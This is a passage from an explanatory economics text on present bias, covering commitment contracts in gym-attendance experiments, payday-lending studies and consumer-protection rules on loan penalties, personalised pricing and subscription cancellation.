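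Someone without present bias who expects to make eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would give up more than that, she must also want the incentive to change her behaviour. On average, members would give up $1.78 above that value for each additional visit they expected an incentive to produce. This estimate excludes the first dollar per visit, which members seemed to overvalue just because it was an incentive.

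The excess measures how far β̂ is below 1, and the gap between expected and actual visits measures how far β is below β̂. Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84, with a long-run benefit of $9.66 a visit. When the average member decides whether to go, this benefit feels like about $5.31, but she had expected it to feel like $8.11. The bias is much stronger than in most laboratory experiments with effort, although the estimates depend on the assumed variation in effort costs.

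They also offered members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times. The second option can never pay more, so it should attract only those who want a commitment. Forty-nine percent chose it, compared with 64 percent when the minimum was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

But between 27 and 34 percent accepted an offer of $80 for coming *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Nearly half of those who agreed to come at least a certain number of times also agreed to come fewer times than that, although no one who wants to control her future behaviour should accept both.

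Random mistakes could explain part of this. If only 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 percent will accept it. People who like saying yes, or who trust that a researcher's offer must be good for them, would also accept both contracts. The members were well educated, and few failed the checks on attention and understanding. They also seem to have known which contract was which, because those who planned to come often were more confident of meeting a minimum and less confident of staying below a maximum.

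Members who committed to more visits had only slightly lower estimates of β and β̂ than the rest, so the contracts did not select those who most needed help. To make members more aware of their bias, the researchers showed some of them a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This information lowered the estimate of β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 and made members willing to give up more for incentives that would change their behaviour. But it also made them 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract for more visits, since members who realise they will often stay at home can see that they may lose the $80.

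### Paying for each visit instead

The contracts got people to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues randomly chose some gym members to be offered $80 for making at least 12 visits, whether or not they had wanted the contract. The offer raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. But 35 percent of those who had wanted it missed the target. The researchers estimate that people who chose this contract were worse off by an average of $18.69 each, judged by their long-run preferences. Some missed out on the $80, while others put off their visits and then had to go on inconvenient days towards the end.

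Whoever offers the contract can spend the forfeited money on something else. When Carrera and colleagues take this into account, the contract does slightly more good than harm. Offering it raises attendance by an average of 1.22 visits per member, counting those who refuse. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would raise attendance by the same amount, with a much larger net benefit of $4.39 per member. The contract gives some people a very strong reason to go at the end of the month and gives everyone else no additional reason. The payment gives everyone a small additional reason to go each day, so the extra visits happen when going is only slightly too much trouble.

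Like the first section's pay rate of 1/β, the best payment makes the discounted reward equal to the true benefit, so β(b + p) = b, where b is the long-run benefit and p is the payment. The average estimates give a payment of about $7.90. Carrera and colleagues allow for differences between members and get $7.54.

Someone has to fund these payments, and members without present bias get them too. The calculation assumes that the funder can recover the money without affecting anyone's behaviour, for example if an employer lowers everyone's bonus by the same amount. Subsidies are less attractive if money is hard to raise, but for a harmful habit the policy to compare would be a tax, which raises money.

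According to FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in a database of replications, Brodeur reanalyzed the data in 2024 and confirmed all the main results. The reanalysis checks the calculations but doesn't show whether people elsewhere would behave the same way.

Commitment schemes can also put a prize at risk instead of people's own money. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* followed overweight adults at six company gyms for a year. Lottery winners could claim their prize only if they had met a goal of two gym visits a week. The lotteries ended at 26 weeks. Attendance then fell among people who had taken part in both weekly draws and a final long-term draw, but at 52 weeks it was still higher than in the control group. People who had taken part only in the weekly draws did no better than the control group by then.

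### Evidence of real demand

Carrera and colleagues don't conclude that all demand for commitment is a mistake. Just over half of the members who committed to more visits refused the matching contract for fewer visits. The amounts members would give up for incentives also show that many wanted to change their future behaviour. They may prefer a reward for each visit to the risk of losing $80.

Larger stakes and more experience may also reduce mistakes. Carrera and colleagues point out that the data-entry workers and the Philippine savers had more at stake than the gym members. The workers most affected by payday also kept choosing targets for months, which a single moment of confusion can't explain.

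Paying for commitment is stronger evidence that people want it than accepting it for free. In Schilbach's study of drinking in India, about a third of participants chose payments that depended on staying sober even when this meant giving up money. In his 2018 lecture on workplace discipline, Laibson says that people rarely pay for commitment in experiments and calls this study a notable exception. Carrera and colleagues note that people could also pay for a contract if they misjudge its value badly enough.

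People may also want commitment for reasons other than weak willpower. In the laboratory experiments of *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often committed in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting, and so earned more of these rewards. A model in which people commit when their motivation is high fitted their choices better than one in which they commit because they fear giving in later.

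Outside experiments, Laibson finds few commitments that behavioural economists didn't design. Examples include using software that blocks websites, buying alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand and, among Korean consumers, turning down free credit. Many people also delete apps to stop themselves from using them, and Laibson claims to have saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app. Deleting an app is easy to do and to reverse, so it avoids most of the drawbacks that make people refuse commitment in the 2015 model. But because it is so easy to reverse, it works only when the slight trouble of reinstalling the app is enough to deter the person.

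## Legal limits on contracts with present-biased consumers

Governments restrict some contract terms that let sellers and lenders profit from customers who misjudge their own future behaviour. Whether such a law helps depends partly on how we define a benefit to someone whose preferences at different times conflict.

### Whose preferences should count

In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi give two reasons for judging contracts by long-run preferences. The first, which they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, is that present bias mostly concerns very short periods. Only this week's self wants this week to count for much more than later weeks. Many earlier selves wanted to weight the weeks more equally, so it seems reasonable to side with the majority. The second reason, which is similar to Akerlof's, is that the desire for immediate gratification may often be a mistake.

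The objection is that no self has authority over the others, however many of them agree. In the example with seven hours of work on 1 April or eight on 15 April, the February self prefers the seven hours, but the April self has to do the work, and her wish to wait isn't a mistake just because an earlier self disagreed. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) use long-run preferences to evaluate payday lending laws in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, and they acknowledge in an earlier version (2020) that this standard is controversial.

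A stricter test avoids the dispute by allowing an intervention only if it benefits the person's self at every date. Forcing the person to work on 1 April fails this test because, with β = 0.8, the 1 April self would rather do eight hours of work at a later date.

A lasting rule can pass even when a single intervention fails. Suppose that a pleasure worth 9 causes a harm of 10 the next day, and β is again 0.8. Banning the pleasure today makes today's self worse off by 9 − 8 = 1. But she gains 0.8 × (10 − 9) = 0.8 for each later day the ban continues, so she is better off overall if it lasts at least two more days. Her later selves also gain, because they no longer suffer for the previous day's pleasure.

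Naive borrowing can also fail the stricter test. In the loan example with β = 0.5, the naive borrower takes 3 instead of 2 and repays 1 and then 2, instead of 1 each time. The self who signs is worse off by her long-run preferences, and both later selves face a heavier burden. This assumes that the later selves get nothing from the extra money. If she spent it on something enjoyed entirely on the first repayment date, that day's self would gain 1 and lose only 0.75.

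### Why price regulation is difficult

DellaVigna and Malmendier find no role for price regulation when buyers are sophisticated, since even a monopolist charges them the efficient price per use. In the gym example with uniform effort costs, that price is 1, although a visit costs the firm 4. If a law banned prices below cost, a sophisticated buyer would go a quarter of the time instead of half, and the total gain from the contract would fall from 1.5 to 1.125. A price cap on a leisure good could do similar harm by removing a charge that helps her avoid overconsumption.

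With naive buyers, a regulator could sometimes improve on the market price, but it would need to know the firm's costs, the long-run benefit of a visit and β. In the version of the gym example where high effort costs are more common than low ones, the firm charges about 0.33 and the efficient price is 1. Correcting the price would raise the total gain only from 0.48 to 0.50, whereas a regulator who mistakenly set it at the firm's cost of 4 would reduce the gain to 0.25.

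A cap on the flat fee could limit how much a monopolist takes from naive buyers without changing how often they use the service, but a regulator would need to know enough about the firm's costs to set a cap that keeps it in business.

### Banning large penalties for small delays

Regulating the structure of a loan contract requires less information than setting its price. Heidhues and Kőszegi propose requiring lenders to let borrowers postpone small repayments without a disproportionately large penalty. In the simplest version, the contract sets a single interest rate for any amount the borrower postpones.

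For a sophisticated borrower with β = 1/2, the best interest rate is 100 percent. Postponing one unit of repayment means paying two later, which feels like paying one when she decides. The rate offsets her bias, so she repays evenly, as she would under a fixed schedule. A slightly naive borrower postpones a little more than she expected, but the contract no longer turns this small error into a large one.

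The table gives each borrower's net gain under long-run preferences when β = 1/2, lenders compete and know β, and repaying x lowers utility by x²/2. In the last column, the law also caps interest on postponed payments at zero.

| | No regulation | Penalty ban | Penalty ban and zero interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Partly naive, β̂ = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Fully naive | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

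The ban alone works well here even for the fully naive borrower, who borrows 2.23 instead of 3. Heidhues and Kőszegi's general proof that the ban helps covers only slightly naive borrowers, because in other cases a very naive borrower may still greatly overestimate how much she will repay at first. For very naive borrowers, they suggest also limiting how much can be postponed or capping the interest rate. They show that for some common forms of the disutility of repayment, including the one in the table, the ban with a zero cap is always better for naive borrowers than no regulation.

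The cap harms sophisticated borrowers with a strong bias, who want a high interest rate because it gives them a reason to repay early. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore recommend a cap only if there is good reason to believe that many borrowers are naive.

If lenders can't observe β, the penalty ban hurts sophisticated borrowers by reducing the subsidy they get from naive ones, but total welfare still rises if the naive borrowers are only slightly naive. Every borrower, including those the ban helps, would oppose it when signing, because each expects to repay on time and get the cheap terms.

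In this model, a law that fixed the efficient loan and repayment schedule would do even better than the proposed ban. But it would hurt borrowers whose needs change, like the saver who can't spend more in an emergency. The ban leaves borrowers some flexibility.

### American rules on mortgages and credit cards

Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same principle in American law. In July 2008, the Federal Reserve restricted prepayment penalties on high-interest mortgages. Lenders could charge them only in the first two years, and only if the monthly payment stayed the same for the first four. This stopped lenders from raising payments soon after signing and then collecting a penalty when the borrower refinanced.

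The Credit CARD Act of 2009 prohibits card companies from charging interest on the part of a balance that a customer repays within the grace period. Companies also cannot retroactively charge the higher, post-introductory rate for the introductory period, and late fees must be "reasonable and proportional" to the violation. These provisions reduce the cost of repaying slightly less or slightly later than planned, but they still allow a high interest rate on what the customer continues to owe.

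Opponents argued that such laws would reduce lending and exclude some borrowers. Heidhues and Kőszegi's model also predicts less lending, which they consider a benefit because naive customers were borrowing too much. This argument is weaker for someone who correctly expects a high cost and borrows because of an emergency. The model leaves out emergencies and default, so it gives no estimate of how many borrowers are in that position.

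### Firms that know who is naive

Data about individual customers can help a firm offer the most exploitative terms to the people most likely to accept them. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, illustrate this with bank overdrafts. In their example, the bank has no costs. Each customer values a basic account at $3 and wants to overdraw by 2 − a dollars, where a is the charge per dollar overdrawn. Naive customers overdraw by another $2 without expecting to or benefiting from it, for example because they mistime a bill payment.

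If half the customers are naive and the bank can't tell who they are, it charges $1 per dollar of overdraft. This unrealistically high charge keeps the arithmetic simple. If the bank can identify the naive customers, it charges them $2 and the sophisticated ones nothing.

| Net benefit per customer | Same terms for everyone | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| Competing banks, sophisticated customer | $5.50 | $5 |
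| Competing banks, naive customer | $3.50 | $3 |
| One bank, sophisticated customer | $0 | $0 |
| One bank, naive customer | −$2 | −$4 |
| One bank's average profit | $5.50 | $6 |

When competing banks can tell naive customers from sophisticated ones, both groups are worse off. If banks offer everyone the same terms, they expect to earn so much from unexpected overdrafts that they pay each new customer $2 to open an account. Sophisticated customers collect the $2 and avoid those overdrafts. Once banks can identify them, sophisticated customers no longer get the $2, and naive customers face a higher overdraft charge.

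The result would be different if heavy users overdrew because they valued the convenience. A monopolist that could identify them would lower their overdraft charge and raise their account fee, and total welfare would increase. It can't do this with naive customers, because they won't pay in advance for overdrafts they don't expect.

Heidhues and Kőszegi find a similar result for loans to people with present bias. Lenders offer too much credit to earn interest that naive borrowers don't expect to pay. With better information, they lend even more to people who are likely to be naive and less to the rest. The increase generally does more harm than the reduction does good, because each further unit of excess lending is more harmful than the last. In their model, total welfare falls if borrowers are prudent in the economic sense, meaning that they save more when the future is riskier.

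Targeting doesn't always lower total welfare. Suppose a phone company charges a lot for extra minutes, and sophisticated customers give up useful calls to avoid the charge. If the company could identify them perfectly, it would drop the charge for them and they would make those calls. Naive customers would still pay it, but total welfare would rise. Heidhues and Kőszegi say direct evidence of firms targeting naive customers is limited, although they think it likely happens.

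American regulators have begun to address personalised prices in general. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy in August 2026 that would require companies to disclose that they personalise prices and what types of data they use. The FTC had earlier found that companies used shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long items stayed in their online carts.

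Disclosure could help people compare prices, but the naive bank customer already knows the overdraft charge. She misjudges how often she will pay it, and knowing why the bank chose that charge wouldn't correct her mistake. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

### Payday borrowers who expect to borrow again

Naivety about present bias seems likely to harm payday loan customers. A typical loan costs $15 for each $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent. In 2011 and 2012, American customers borrowed again within 30 days after more than 80 percent of these loans. Critics call this a debt trap, and 18 states had banned payday lending by 2019.

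Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,205 customers at 41 shops of a large payday lender between January and March 2019. On average, customers estimated a 70 percent chance that they would take another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. In the control group, 74 percent did.

Customers who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced customers were right on average. Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 experts, who on average predicted that borrowers would underestimate the chance by 30 points.

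The researchers measured how much present bias borrowers expected of themselves by offering some of them $100 for avoiding payday loans for eight weeks and asking how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Suppose a borrower thinks she has a 40 percent chance of avoiding a loan without the reward and a 60 percent chance with it. If she is time-consistent and indifferent to risk, the reward is worth $50 to her, which is $60 in expected money minus $10 for the effort of avoiding a loan. As with the gym members, a value above $50 means she wants to change her future behaviour.

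On average, borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more than such a time-consistent person would. Their dislike of risk should have lowered this value, so their desire to change was even stronger than the 30 percent difference alone would indicate. The researchers estimate a β of about 0.72 and a β̂ of about 0.75, which means these borrowers have a substantial bias but know about most of it.

Skiba and Tobacman's evidence of naivety among payday borrowers relies on the timing of defaults, so it is open to Heidhues and Strack's objection about completion times. A time-consistent borrower who occasionally gets a large payment might keep renewing a loan while she waits for one, then default if it doesn't come. Asking borrowers for predictions avoids relying on timing alone.

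### Bans and limits on repeat borrowing

Allcott and colleagues used their estimates of β and β̂ to simulate different laws. In the simulations, borrowers got 98 percent of the benefit that a time-consistent person would get from payday loans, so a ban eliminated much more benefit than harm. Lower caps on loan size also reduced welfare.

Limits on repeat borrowing did better because they push people to repay sooner, which even a sophisticated borrower may want, given her long-run preferences. In the 2020 simulations, a requirement to repay by the third period slightly raised welfare in some cases and lowered it in others. The 2022 version also concludes that such limits might help. The limits work like the deadlines for workers, and do harm when they force someone to repay at an especially bad time.

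In this model, a ban can help borrowers who remain naive if the cost of repaying doesn't vary much. They may renew a loan again and again because they always expect to repay next time. If borrowers soon learn from experience, their losses from borrowing too much are limited, and a ban is likely to do more harm than good. A study by Bertrand and Morse suggests that disclosure is a milder way to help new customers. First-time borrowers borrowed less when they received information about fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing.

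The welfare results are less certain than the comparison between predictions and behaviour. The simulations don't account for the possibility that people would save more if they couldn't get payday loans, and they assume no biases other than present bias and mistaken predictions. A limit on renewals might also lead people to take more separate loans. Measuring borrowers' welfare by something other than their long-run preferences would probably strengthen the case against most of these laws.

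### Making subscriptions easier to cancel

Rules on cancellation affect a seller's profit from naive customers without regulating prices. In the earlier renewal example, the firm charged 20 and set the effort of cancelling at 14.5, for a gain of 5.5. If a law limited that effort to 1, the buyer would cancel any renewal priced above about 1.43, so the firm could gain at most about 0.43 from her mistake.

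Making cancellation easy also prevents people from putting it off day after day. The gym member who kept postponing her cancellation letter might cancel at once if she only had to click a button online.

As the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) explains, the agency adopted a general federal rule of this kind in the United States in October 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply with all of it. The court held that the FTC had failed to carry out a required preliminary analysis, not that easy cancellation was a bad policy.

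The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the agency included no draft rule in its notice and asked whether a new rule was necessary. In July, Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026) reported that no federal click-to-cancel rule was yet in force.

Older federal law still applies. The FTC's original rule, from 1973, covers plans such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which a seller sends goods unless the customer declines them. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to only 25 sellers. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 matters more because it covers all kinds of online subscriptions that continue unless the customer cancels. It requires sellers to disclose the terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

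The FTC has brought cases over subscription practices against companies including Amazon, Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. On 2 October 2026, it joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to explain how to cancel automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. Such cases enforce a general duty, but a detailed rule could specify in advance what counts as a simple cancellation process.

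Some states and cities have their own rules on automatic renewal. Connecticut has introduced new protections for consumers (Lockhart, 2026, *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal*), and New York State and California also regulate the practice. New York City's rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires businesses to let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Penalties start at $525, and the business may also have to refund the customer (New York City, 2026, *NYC's “Click to Cancel” rule is now in effect*).

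A cancellation button does little for someone who has forgotten the subscription. The city also requires reminders in some cases, including for free trials longer than a month. That rule wouldn't have covered the newspaper trials in Miller and colleagues' experiment, which lasted two or four weeks. If inattention is the main cause of inertia, as their evidence suggests, reminders may matter more than easier cancellation.

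### Learning, competition and access to credit

The payday study shows that customers can learn to predict their own behavior without legal protection. But payday borrowers make the same decision often and soon see the result. Most people take out few mortgages, so they have less opportunity to learn, and a mistake on the first can be expensive. Even in payday lending, there are always new customers who haven't yet learned.

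Competition can return profits to naive customers, but it may give firms little reason to correct those customers' mistakes. In the overdraft example, suppose a rival taught naive customers to avoid unexpected overdrafts and offered them a free account with no overdraft charge. The account would be worth $5 to them. But once taught, they would get $5.50 by staying with a bank that pays new customers $2 and charges for overdrafts, so the rival would spend money teaching them and gain no customers.

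Gottlieb and Zhang's theorem is an argument against regulating long exclusive loans, at least if lenders know the borrower's β. It is a much weaker argument against regulating credit cards, which aren't exclusive, or payday loans, which last only two weeks. Chatterjee and Garrett's argument against regulation applies only to borrowers with correct beliefs.

Concerns about access to credit are strongest for outright bans. Someone who needs money for an urgent repair loses the loan, even if she knows exactly what it will cost her. If the law bans only disproportionate penalties, she can still borrow, though perhaps less or on worse initial terms, because lenders expect to collect less from borrowers who fall behind.
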